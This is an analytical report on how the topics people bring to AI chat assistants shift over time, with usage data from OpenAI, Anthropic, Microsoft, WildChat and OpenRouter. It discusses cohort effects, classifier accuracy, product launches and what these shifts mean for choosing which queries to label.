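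The total variation distance between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no categories in common. Here the differences are 0, 12, 10, 7, 5 and 4 percentage points, which add up to 38, so the distance is 0.19. A developer who had divided 100 labels according to the July 2024 mix would have to move 19 of them to match the mix a year later.

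The size of the measured change depends on how the researchers categorize the messages. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025, a distance of 0.20. The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted: to ask for information or advice, to have ChatGPT do something, or to express a thought or feeling. In July 2024, asking and doing were equally common and expressing was just under 8%. A year later, asking had risen to 51.6% and expressing to 13.8%, while doing had fallen to 34.6%, a distance of only about 0.11. Splitting a category can reveal change within it but cannot reduce the distance, so dividing the topics in the table more finely would give a distance of at least 0.19.

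ChatGPT received 451 million consumer messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that period, from 213 million to 716 million a day, although their share fell by 20 percentage points. The number of messages also rose for every topic in the table, including those whose share fell.

The topics with the best answers did not consistently grow fastest in the records. Chatterji and colleagues used another classifier to judge, from the next message, whether an answer had satisfied the user. Over the whole period, self-expression had more than seven good interactions for every bad one, and it was growing. Multimedia had the lowest ratio, 1.7, yet its share more than tripled. Technical help was next lowest at 2.7, and its share fell by more than half. These ratios are averages, so they can't show whether a topic grew because its answers had improved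 from terrible to passable. They also leave out anyone who gave up without replying.

### Newcomers or changed habits

Chatterji and colleagues tested whether newcomers had caused the fall in the work share by looking separately at people who had first used ChatGPT by the end of June 2024. This group's non-work share rose from about 53% at almost the same rate as the share for all users, whereas it should have stayed flat if newcomers were the cause. Later cohorts did send more personal messages than earlier ones, which explains some of the rise, but most of it came from changes within cohorts. The work share also fell in every age group.

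Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in messages per user to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses. Both could also explain the change in what people ask, but cohort data can't separate them, because each month brings newer models and gives everyone in a cohort another month of experience. Different cohorts compared on the same date have the same models available, but they differ in experience and in who joined. Comparing them after the same length of use removes the difference in experience, but the models will have changed.

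Suppose the non-work share rises by 2 points a month in every cohort, and on any given date each cohort is 0.2 points above the one that joined a month earlier. Two quite different accounts fit these invented numbers exactly:

| | Effect of newer models, per month | Effect of experience, per month | How much more personal each new cohort is from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models only | 2 points | 0 | 0.2 points |
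| Discovery only | 0 | 2 points | 2.2 points |

In the second account, newcomers have one month less experience, which lowers their share of personal queries by 2 points, but that share started 2.2 points higher. Any mixture of the two accounts fits equally well.

For the discovery-only account to hold, people who joined a year apart would have to differ by 26 points before either group had learned anything, which is a lot to assume. Newer users in the real data also sent more personal messages than earlier users, despite having less experience. Individual experience is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, unless the later users were very different people. Models could explain the rest, but publicity, prices and rival products also change over time, and someone who signs up in 2025 may already have heard from friends about uses that took the first users a year to find.

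Total messages from the earliest users declined somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024, and by mid-2025 were higher than ever. If people mostly discover uses in their first months, this growth should have come sooner. A change in the product or its surroundings around late 2024 better explains the timing, though the total also depends on how many of these users leave and return.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) has independent data on individual participants, which avoids the problem of people entering and leaving a cohort. It measures the diversity of each person's topics with an index that is zero if they ask about only one topic and rises as their messages spread more evenly over more topics. Diversity rose steadily and increased markedly after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and participants increasingly asked about health and mental health. The steady rise is consistent with people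 slowly discovering new uses. The timing of the marked increase suggests that the new model contributed, but there is no comparison group of similar people who kept the old model to confirm this.

### The series up to September 2026

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, the dataset uses the same classifier instructions and definition of seeking information as the 2025 paper. The two series still differ for the months they both cover.

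| | July 2024 | Mid-2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, Chatterji and colleagues | 36% | 24% | |
| Writing, Signals | 34.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information, Chatterji and colleagues | 14% | 24% | |
| Seeking information, Signals | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.2% |

In Signals, the share of messages seeking information rose by 1.6 percentage points over the first year, compared with 10 points in the paper by Chatterji and colleagues. These are very different estimates of how fast the mix is changing. The samples differ in at least two ways. Signals samples messages directly, without first sampling conversations. According to OpenAI's first guide to the dataset, Signals also includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, whereas Chatterji and colleagues removed users who declared a younger age but kept those who declared none.

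If requests for information tend to come in short conversations, the paper's method would give them a larger share. That could explain the gap in 2025 but not the one in 2024, when the paper's figure was the lower of the two, unless conversation lengths changed a great deal between them. Sample size is unlikely to explain the gaps, because even with the 100,000 messages a month that Signals first sampled, chance would typically move a share of 20% by only about 0.1 points. Signals now samples a million messages a month and has revised earlier months to match.

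Measuring change within one series is safest. In Signals, work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The difference between the paper's figure of 27% for June 2025 and the Signals figure of 32.2% for September 2026 is not evidence that work use recovered, because it may come entirely from the different samples.

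Signals suggests that the decline in writing has slowed. Its share fell by about 0.8 percentage points a month from July 2024 to June 2025 and by about 0.3 points a month over the next 15 months. In August 2026, seeking information overtook writing for the first time, by 0.1 points. Writing moved back ahead in September, when its share rose from 20.6% to 21.4%, reversing almost three months of decline at the recent rate.

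A query type's share can also hold steady for years and then shift within a labelling cycle, surprising developers who expected it to stay stable. Search Engine Journal found that information seeking made up between 10.7% and 12.1% of work messages every month from July 2024 to July 2026, then rose to 13.9% in August and 15.2% in September.

Practical guidance has been the largest topic in Signals every month since March 2025. It stood at 28.1% in September 2026, while "coding help" had fallen to 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The 4.6% probably covers all technical help, including mathematics and data analysis, because the published topic series does not report programming separately. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that multimedia had reached 7.8% by the summer.

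### New users and a changing population

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, new users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The analysis covers a 0.1% sample of accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to 31 May. Only people who joined before December could have reached six months by then, so the six-month figures describe about six weeks of sign-ups.

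The growth in messages is the more informative of the two results because it compares the latest 28 days with the first 28. The count of tasks is cumulative, so it cannot fall. Someone who edits emails every week, plans one holiday a year and asks about tax each spring will keep adding tasks even if their habits never change. The doubling of the count therefore does not show that the mix of a person's requests has changed, but it does show that a developer who labelled only requests from people's first month would miss many of the tasks they bring later.

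ChatGPT's user population is changing too. In its first few months, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. Chatterji and colleagues put the figure at 48% by June 2025, and in OpenAI's June 2026 data, users with typically feminine names accounted for most of the traffic. Those users are more likely to ask for writing and practical guidance, and less likely to ask for technical help. Their growing share may have contributed to the decline in technical help, but it should also have increased the share of writing requests, which fell.

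A shift towards older users cannot explain the fall in the work share either. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that people over 35 continued to gain share in nearly every country in the first quarter of 2026. Older users generally send more work messages, except for those over 65. In the 2025 paper, about 23% of messages from users under 26 were work-related. Even if people over 35 sent work messages at twice that rate, moving 10 points of traffic to them from the under-26s would raise the work share by only about 2 points, whereas it actually fell by 20 points.

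Language matters more for labelling than the topic shares suggest. Over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Since July 2023, user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their shares of users. A tutoring question counts as tutoring in any language, but a grader who can judge the answer in English may be unable to judge it in Burmese, so the labels needed for practical guidance could change considerably even if its share stayed at 29%.

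Uses also vary by country. Multimedia makes up more than one in ten messages in Brazil and Colombia, well above the global figure. Fast growth in those countries would raise multimedia's global share even if individual users didn't change what they did.

### Programming and uses without a category

Chatterji and colleagues think programmers may have moved from chat to other tools, including code editors and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In May 2026, OpenAI likewise said that Codex was probably taking over some technical work. This explanation is plausible, but the published totals do not show whether it is correct.

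Technical help's share of messages fell partly because personal use grew, and technical help is less common in personal messages than in work messages. It also became less common within each group. Its share of work messages fell from 18% to just over 10% in a year, and the overall figures imply that its share of personal messages fell from about 7% to 3%. If both shares had stayed at their 2024 levels while the proportion of work messages fell, technical help would have gone from 12% of all messages to about 10%. The growth of personal use therefore doesn't explain the remaining 5 points of the decline.

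Programming's share of ChatGPT messages may have fallen because programmers moved to other tools, or because new users had little interest in code. However, the number of technical messages in ChatGPT more than doubled over the same year, so growth more than offset any departures. A direct test would check whether people send fewer programming messages in chat after they start using a coding agent. Until someone runs that test, a developer would be unwise to cut programming labels because of the share in chat, particularly if the same model also runs in the coding tools.

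A fixed list of categories can also hide changes in what people ask about. The classifier assigns each message to only one category, and the categories mostly describe what the user wants done. Health has a category within practical guidance, but someone asking about their health might upload a photograph of a rash (image analysis), ask for a letter to an insurer (writing) or look up a drug (specific information). Health questions could increase in all three without the health category growing. Within practical guidance, tutoring could also fall and health advice rise while the total stayed at 29%.

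Categories with similar names on two different lists can appear to show opposite trends. While "seeking information" was rising as a share of work messages worldwide, "getting information" fell from 11.6% of work messages in the United States in early 2025 to 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026. Both trends can be true because "seeking information" is a type of request made to a chatbot, while "getting information" is a task from a government database of occupations.

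OpenAI has begun to sort ChatGPT use into finer categories. Its June 2026 analysis of new users distinguished 53 capabilities, and *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. In the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities fell from an average of 56.0% of classified work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Work requests are therefore spreading into less common activities, for which a developer who labels by volume will have collected the fewest examples.

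## Usage records from other assistants and from shared conversations

Programming's share of queries has fallen in other chat products as well as in ChatGPT, and records from Claude suggest where some of that use went. Researchers have also followed individual users of Microsoft's Copilot and of ChatGPT, and their studies differ on how much people change what they ask for after they start using a chatbot. The studies also cover such different groups of people that one product's mix of queries is a poor guide to another's.

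### Coding and education on Claude

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on Claude use, called the Anthropic Economic Index. For each report, a Claude model matches sampled conversations to tasks in a US government database of occupations. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared samples from January, March and August 2025. *Economic primitives* (2026) added data from November 2025, and *Learning curves* (2026) added data from the week of 5–12 February 2026. The table separates Claude.ai, the chat site, from the API, which developers use to build Claude into other software.

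| | Jan 2025 | Mar 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics, Claude.ai | 37.2% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 34% | 35% |
| Education, Claude.ai | 9.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% | 15% | |
| Ten most common tasks, Claude.ai | 21% | | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Computing and mathematics, API | | | 44% | 46% | |

(The August shares for Claude.ai subjects come from Appel and colleagues' chart; their text has slightly lower ones.)

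The ten most common tasks' share of usage rose by three percentage points over ten months, then fell by five over the next three months. Almost every task in the February sample had also appeared in an earlier one, so people were mostly making the same kinds of request in different proportions. A developer can handle this shift more easily than new kinds of request, because labels for those tasks may already exist.

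Anthropic thinks coding is moving from Claude.ai to the API, where its coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for a large share of the sampled traffic. This fits the suggestion that programmers left ChatGPT for other tools, but the shares don't prove it. The API share depends partly on how Claude Code divides its work, because it splits a task into many small API calls that each count separately. When a programmer moves one job from the chat site to Claude Code, the chat total falls by one and the API total might rise by twenty.

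Anthropic's figures are also hard to reconcile. The company reports that computing's share of Claude.ai use fell by 18% between August and February. An 18% fall from August's 37% would leave about 30%, but the February share was 35%.

Some apparent drift comes from how usage is sorted into tasks. The database contains two near-identical tasks about modifying software to correct errors. By August 2025, the share of one had risen from 2.5% to 3.8%, while the other's had fallen from 4.8% to 2.7%. Their combined share had changed little, from 7.3% to 6.5%. A developer who relied on the separate figures to target labelling would have moved labels from one task to its near-duplicate.

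Appel and colleagues also used a newer Claude model to sort the August sample. It classified 49% of conversations as ones in which people handed over a task instead of working through it with Claude. The previous model classified 45% of the same sample that way. The January figure was 41%, so the change of model may account for half of the apparent rise.

### Students, newcomers and long-standing users

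Anthropic also sorts conversations by purpose. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. If work makes up the rest, it stayed at 46%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter break, and links the growth in personal use to casual users who signed up from about February.

Some of that growth follows automatically from the fall in coursework. If the other two purposes had kept their relative sizes, personal use would still have risen to 38%. Newcomers probably don't explain all of the remaining four points. In February, 44% of conversations from the newest accounts were personal, compared with 38% from accounts a year old. At those rates, newcomers would have to supply about two thirds of all conversations to raise the average from 38% to 42%. Questions about sport were among those that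 grew, and the sampling week included the Super Bowl and the opening of the Winter Olympics. One week of traffic can't show whether that growth lasted.

People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to be using Claude for work. Their conversations were also about 5 points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap in success was about 3 points among people with the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after also controlling for country, model and type of use.

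This may mean that people learn to use Claude well. But the first people to sign up may have been more skilled from the start, and Anthropic could not observe people who had signed up a year earlier and since stopped using Claude. If poor answers drove those people away, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' model of retention, the people who stayed would look more successful even if nobody had learned anything.

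### Microsoft's Copilot

For *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 37.5 million Copilot conversations from 7 January to 25 September 2025, or about 144,000 a day, excluding business and education accounts. Software gave each conversation one of 30 topic labels based on a summary of it, according to Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) in Microsoft's announcement of the research, also titled *It's About Time*. Neither publication reports how often the labels were right.

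Programming fell furthest in the rankings between January and September, and "society, culture and history" rose furthest. The mix was less stable on computers, where 20 different combinations of topic and purpose appeared in the monthly top ten over the nine months, compared with 11 on phones. Searching for health information was the most common combination on phones every month.

These are ranks, so a developer can't use them to work out how many labels to move. If five topics have shares between 6.0% and 6.4%, a gain of half a percentage point can move one of them from fifth place to first. If the leading topic has 20% and the next has 10%, the leader can lose several points and still rank first.

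Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that existing users broadened their habits and that less technical people joined, but they did not measure how much each contributed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) could separate the two for an earlier version, Bing Copilot, because they followed 11,905 people from their first recorded conversation, between April and September 2024. They treated anyone with no conversations in the first three months of that year as new.

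Across all new users, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, and requests to reach a particular website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. More complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. The two declines add up to 16.8 points, so the total variation distance over the six months was at least 0.168. ChatGPT's topic mix shifted by 0.19 over a year, although the categories differ.

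The people active on the fewest days showed no significant change in what they wanted from the assistant, and heavier users usually changed much less than usage as a whole. People who joined later behaved differently from the start, so most of the drift came from changes in who was using the assistant. Individual users also brought roughly 10% to 30% fewer different purposes and subjects in the last quarter of their active days than in the first.

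### WildChat and the people it attracts

Outside researchers rarely get access to company logs, so many rely on WildChat, a dataset of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators offered free use of the models through Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and applications, to users who agreed to let them collect the conversations. The latest version runs from spring 2023 to July 2025. Developers also train and test models on WildChat, so its composition matters beyond the study of usage.

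WildChat's offer attracted an unusual group of users. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations from WildChat and Bing Copilot into the same 30 subjects and compared people active on ten days or fewer. Programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Bing Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. WildChat's users most resembled Bing Copilot's heaviest users.

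WildChat is also a poor record of individuals, because it identifies people only by a hashed IP address. *Bowling with ChatGPT* counted 2.6 million such addresses, nearly 95% of which had only one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

Programs probably sent some of the requests. Hicke and Tomlinson searched for requests that began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, and found that these made up 39% of the data. Most of the common templates appeared in bursts after September 2024. The most common, with 200,698 copies, was an instruction to play a character named Zexy in a group chat for the gaming platform Blockman Go. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded all data from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis to avoid most of this traffic.

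That template may explain the most striking trend in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026), a study of 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian network addresses. Self-expression, a category that includes chitchat and role play, was generally below 10% until late 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that people had grown familiar with ChatGPT and begun to use it for more personal conversation.

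Requests to a character in a game chat would fall into the same category and became common at about the same time. The Australian conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns. People who open a chatbot to talk usually reply at least once, whereas a program can send every message as a new conversation. The whole self-expression category contains about 6,300 Australian conversations, equal to 3% of the number of copies of the Zexy template. Ma and colleagues' method has no step for removing templates, so counting templates in the Australian data would be an easy check.

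Ma and colleagues also found that 61.1% of the Australian conversations concerned work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global data. Differences between Australian users and others probably explain only part of that gap. When they sorted WildChat samples from other countries in the same way, the share was 53% in Canada, 51% in the United States and 41% in the United Kingdom. All three exceed OpenAI's global figure, which suggests that WildChat attracts more work use in general. Ma and colleagues also count academic requests as work, while OpenAI's measure concerns paid work.

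Their automatic labels for Australian subjects agreed well with human labels on 100 conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.715 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They did not recheck the classifiers they reused for work, purpose and topic.

### Histories that ChatGPT users donated

ChatGPT users can download their full history and give it to researchers. This avoids one weakness of WildChat, whose users know as they type that others may read their words. People with embarrassing histories may still decline, and those who accept usually already do paid tasks online.

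Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for the 2026 *How People Use ChatGPT*. They compared the first and last three active months of 449 regular users, a median of 20 months apart. The share of each user's conversations labelled as expressing something rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of users. The share requesting information or advice fell by 10.6 points. People who had started at different times changed in parallel, so the shift can't be due to newcomers.

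The "expressing" label is unreliable. One of the researchers read 194 conversations and agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressing" labels. The classifier found 78% of the conversations the researcher put in that category. If those rates hold for the rest of the data, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9%. In a separate reading of 400 such conversations, nearly all also contained a request, as when someone listed symptoms before asking what a medicine does. Many users may therefore be asking for the same kinds of help while telling ChatGPT more about themselves. That would change what graders should look for in an answer more than which topics need labels.

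The classifier for work, coursework and personal use was much better, with 88% accuracy and a kappa of 0.82. Work's share of use had been stable since mid-2024 in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, even as its share of ChatGPT messages worldwide was falling. These participants included many students and few office workers, so their work share had less room to fall.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* draws on 138,231 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Its index of topic diversity rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the index uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this rise is equivalent to going from just under three equally common topics per person to between five and six. Conversations with GPT-4o were 33% more likely to be about health and 52% less likely to be about programming than those with GPT-3.5.

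More frequent use can raise this index on its own, because people who have more conversations have more chances to stray from their usual topics. Someone who has three conversations in a month can cover at most three. The topic labels were right in 70% of the 50 conversations checked, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Labelling errors that stayed steady over time would not make the index rise, though, and a shift from programming to health is harder to attribute to heavier use.

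### Why the studies disagree about individuals

People widened their use in *Bowling with ChatGPT* and narrowed it in Hicke and Tomlinson's study. The length of observation may explain part of the difference. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured a rise of 13.7 points over 20 months, or about 4 points in six months if the rise was steady. Hicke and Tomlinson could follow people for six months at most, and many for less, so a slow change in habits would have looked small compared with the effect of new users arriving.

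The participants also differ between studies. *Bowling with ChatGPT* included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured individual change only in people whose conversations spanned at least a year. People who keep finding new uses for a chatbot are more likely to use it long enough to qualify. The Bing Copilot sample included people who used the assistant on only one day.

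Both results could therefore be right. During a labelling lag of a few months, new users may change the mix of queries more than existing users do, especially in a fast-growing product. Over several years, changes in habits have more time to accumulate.

### Changes that recur

The relative decline of programming is the most widely recorded change. OpenAI's records, the Copilot rankings and *Bowling with ChatGPT* all show it, and computing has also declined on Claude.ai since March 2025. Personal and social subjects have risen in most of the same records. These companies released different models at different times, so no single release is likely to explain the changes they share. The spread of chatbots to less technical people and the move to coding tools are more plausible explanations. General improvement across all the models is another, and these records can't rule it out.

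Factual questions became more common on ChatGPT and less common on Bing Copilot. People had used Bing Copilot much like a search engine, and over 60% of its conversations at the start were simple look-ups. Both products may have been moving towards a more general mix of queries from different starting points. WildChat and Bing Copilot also diverged during 2024, when more complex research requests became rarer in one and more common in the other. A developer who used a trend from WildChat to decide what to label could have shifted labelling in the wrong direction for their own product.

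Changes in education's share of Claude.ai usage are harder to interpret. The share rose in every sample through November 2025, but Copilot users asked less about school subjects during the summer, and coursework on Claude.ai dropped in February. With only a few samples a year, a seasonal swing can look like a trend or hide one.

### Borrowing another product's query mix

A company with a new assistant has no traffic of its own, so it might divide its labels among subjects according to another assistant's traffic. Total variation distance measures how far off that division could be. Hicke and Tomlinson's subject shares for Bing Copilot and WildChat can be compared fairly because the same classifier sorted both into the same 30 subjects. Here "light" users were active on 1 to 10 days and "heavy" users on 26 or more.

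| Mixes compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Bing Copilot: light and heavy users | 0.15 |
| Heavy users: Bing Copilot and WildChat | 0.19 |
| Light users: Bing Copilot and WildChat | 0.32 |

If Microsoft had divided 100 labels for light users according to WildChat's topic mix, it would have had to move 32 of them to match those users' own queries, mostly out of creative writing and programming. ChatGPT's topic mix shifted by less than that in a year (0.19), so in this case a year-old sample of a product's own traffic would probably be a better guide than a new sample from another product. The comparison is rough because the two measurements use different categories.

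Usage can differ even more between products from the same company. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a product for businesses, is for work. The figure for ChatGPT's consumer accounts was 27% in June 2025. The distance between the two is at least 0.55, even when use is divided only into work and everything else.

A developer who relies on a product's worldwide mix of queries can also misjudge what people in one country ask. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India and about a third worldwide. Among the people Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited, the largest subject was translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and health in Brazil. If the developer divided labels according to a worldwide average, coding in India and Urdu translation in Pakistan would get too few.

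People also avoid asking another product questions they expect it to answer badly, so those questions are missing from its log. A developer who copies that log's mix of questions will neglect them too, even if their own model could handle them well. The log is more useful as a source of topics to test. When a topic is common there but rare in the developer's own traffic, grading a few answers can show whether poor quality may be keeping people away.

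## What changes the queries: product launches, the calendar and user adaptation

Product launches, free offers, weekends and tax deadlines all change what people ask chatbots. Researchers who know the dates of these events can check whether the mix of queries changed at the same time. Such comparisons leave little doubt that launches and the calendar change the mix, but they are much weaker evidence on whether better answers change it, because a launch changes many things at once. One large randomised experiment separated the effect of a better model from the effects of publicity and new users, and found that people wrote longer prompts for the better model. But the researchers told participants what to ask for, so the experiment could not test whether a better model leads people to ask for different things.

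### Three image launches

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's image generator with one built into GPT-4o, the chat model itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the new generator could write legible text inside a picture and handle prompts with 10 to 20 objects, while other systems could handle only about five to eight. Multimedia requests spiked in April and then settled well above their old level. Their share rose from 2% to about 7% in the year to July 2025.

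Those two shares alone would be poor evidence that the launch mattered, since a steady gain of 0.4 points a month would have produced nearly the same rise. The spike is better evidence because it came within weeks of the launch, and school terms and tax deadlines don't explain a sudden demand for pictures. The true peak was probably sharper than the published one, because each published share is a 28-day average. If multimedia took 16% of messages for one week and 4% in the weeks on either side, the published figure would never exceed 7%.

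The effects of later launches are harder to see. OpenAI released another image model on 16 December 2025 and ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026) reports that Images 2.0 can make pictures up to three times as wide as they are tall, a shape that suits infographics. In August, OpenAI said multimedia's share had risen to 7.8% since the release of Images 2.0.

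But OpenAI said multimedia use had grown consistently since the start of the year, so part of the growth came before the release of Images 2.0. That earlier growth could be a slow response to December's model. To estimate what the April launch added, an analyst would have to project the January-to-April trend forward and measure how far use in later months exceeded it. Comparing 7.8% with the 7% from mid-2025 would not work, because they come from different samples.

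A spike also creates a problem for anyone choosing queries to label. Suppose multimedia makes up 3% of traffic before a launch, 12% at the peak and 7% once the excitement fades. A developer who sampled before the launch would assign 3 of every 100 labels to multimedia, and one who sampled at the peak would assign 12. The later traffic calls for 7, so the first developer has four too few and the second has five too many, which makes the more recent sample slightly worse.

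### What else a launch changes

A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of everything that changed at about the same time, which in March 2025 included who was using ChatGPT. Pandey, an analyst at the market-data firm Sensor Tower, estimated that downloads of the ChatGPT app more than tripled in the week of 31 March, after the new generator had become available to all free and Plus users. The app's weekly users rose by 27% that week.

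These are a vendor's estimates for the app alone, but an increase of that size could account for a large change in the mix. Suppose 100 existing users devote a steady 4% of their messages to multimedia, 27 new users devote 25%, and everyone sends the same number of messages. Multimedia's overall share then rises from 4% to about 8.5%. A developer could check whether new users explain the change by looking only at accounts that existed before the launch, though some of those belong to lapsed users whom the launch brought back.

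Publicity could also have changed what existing users asked for. Pandey called the surge the "Ghibli effect", after the Japanese film studio whose style people were imitating. Someone who sees a friend's portrait in that style may ask for one too, whether or not the new model is better at anything else. Such a fashion probably explains some of the spike and its rapid fade, but it is a less convincing explanation for the higher level that remained months later.

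OpenAI also made the new generator the default and gave it to free users as well as subscribers. People could refine a picture through ordinary conversation. According to OpenAI's *Den nye ChatGPT Images er her* (2025), the Danish version of its announcement, the December release brought a model up to four times faster and a new ChatGPT feature for exploring image ideas. Any of these changes could increase requests without any improvement in the pictures. Easier editing can raise multimedia's share of messages even if people want no more pictures than before, since a request for one picture followed by five corrections counts as six messages.

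Data from Claude give an idea of how much the interface can matter. In its June 2026 report on Claude use, Anthropic found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat product or Cowork, its product for longer tasks, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the same model family, Sonnet. Different people choose the two products, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who moved users from one product to the other could see a very different log with little change in what people wanted.

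Even if the March 2025 model caused all the lasting growth in image requests, human labels may have contributed only a little to that growth. OpenAI attributed the model's abilities to training on images and text together, combined with "aggressive post-training", the later stage in which developers typically use labels. The model's credits list Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, as an adviser on human data. Labels therefore probably helped, but OpenAI did not say how much, and it released no version trained without them.

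The staggered March release could have supported a better comparison. Customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans were to get the image generator later than everyone else, but they would have seen the same publicity. Subtracting the change in their image requests from the change among consumers would give a figure closer to the effect of access, provided that requests from the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Only OpenAI could run this test, because its public usage data leave out Enterprise and Edu accounts.

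### Rivals, prices and programming on OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to more than 300 models through a single service, and its customers choose which model handles each request. Its records can therefore show where people send their questions when they have a choice, which one company's log cannot. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They saw which model handled each request, when, and how long the text was, but not the text itself. OpenRouter supplied topic labels for about 0.25% of prompts by running the first 1,000 characters of each through a Google classifier.

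Programming grew from about 11% of tokens to more than half. Aubakirova and colleagues date the 11% to early 2025, but consistent subject tags began only in May, so the growth probably took about six months. The growth would look smaller if measured in requests, because programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones by late 2025. Half the tokens therefore came from only 20% to 25% of the requests.

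Longer prompts can raise programming's share of tokens even if programmers send no more requests. If one request in five is about code and all prompts are the same length, programming accounts for 20% of tokens. If programming prompts then become four times as long as the others, it accounts for 50%. Something like this happened on OpenRouter, where the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, mainly because of programming.

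Programming's share was falling on ChatGPT while it grew on OpenRouter, which makes it less likely that people had simply lost interest in code.

A rival's model can also change a developer's query mix. In May 2025, proprietary models handled about 70% of role-play tokens on OpenRouter. By the autumn their share had fallen to 42%, while the share of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) from outside China had risen from 22% to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models attract role-play partly because they filter less content. A proprietary developer would have seen role-play shrink relative to other requests even if its own model had not changed, so this counts as outside drift.

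Price seems to have changed the mix of queries sent to xAI, the company that makes the Grok models. For most of the period, programming often accounted for more than 80% of the tokens sent to its models through OpenRouter. In late November, general technology, role-play and academic requests gained share just as some consumer applications began to offer an xAI model for free. Aubakirova and colleagues infer from the timing that the offer brought in people who weren't developers. If they are right, it changed the mix within weeks, far faster than most labelling projects could.

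In their comparison across models, a price 10% lower went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. A price cut on a single model could have a much larger effect, because expensive models are often better, and in the comparison their quality attracts users whom the price would otherwise put off.

### Users who stay with the first model that works

Aubakirova and colleagues also grouped users by the month in which they first tried a given model and counted how many kept using it. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active with it in the fifth month, as were about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later groups dropped out faster. For GPT-4o Mini, only the July 2024 launch group stayed in large numbers, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, no group did.

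The proposed explanation is that some people have a task no existing model can do. They try each new release, and when one works, they build their software and habits around it. Aubakirova and colleagues call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. People who adopt the model later tend to have less pressing needs or a tool that already works for them, so they leave more easily.

If this is true, much of a new model's effect on the query mix comes around its launch, when it attracts people whose tasks no earlier model could do. A developer who improves tax answers a year after a rival solved the problem would attract few tax questions, however good the labels. Existing users' queries would also change less than the frequent release of new models suggests.

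The retention data are not a direct test of this explanation. OpenRouter's classifier produces only aggregate counts, which cannot be matched to individual customers, so nobody could check whether the loyal users shared a newly solved task. People who try a model in its first weeks may be keener or more expert than those who come later. Some may appear loyal only because nobody has updated a program they wrote to call that model. a16z, the investment firm whose staff helped write the study, describes later users as "more casually experimenting", which is a difference between people and may have little to do with the model.

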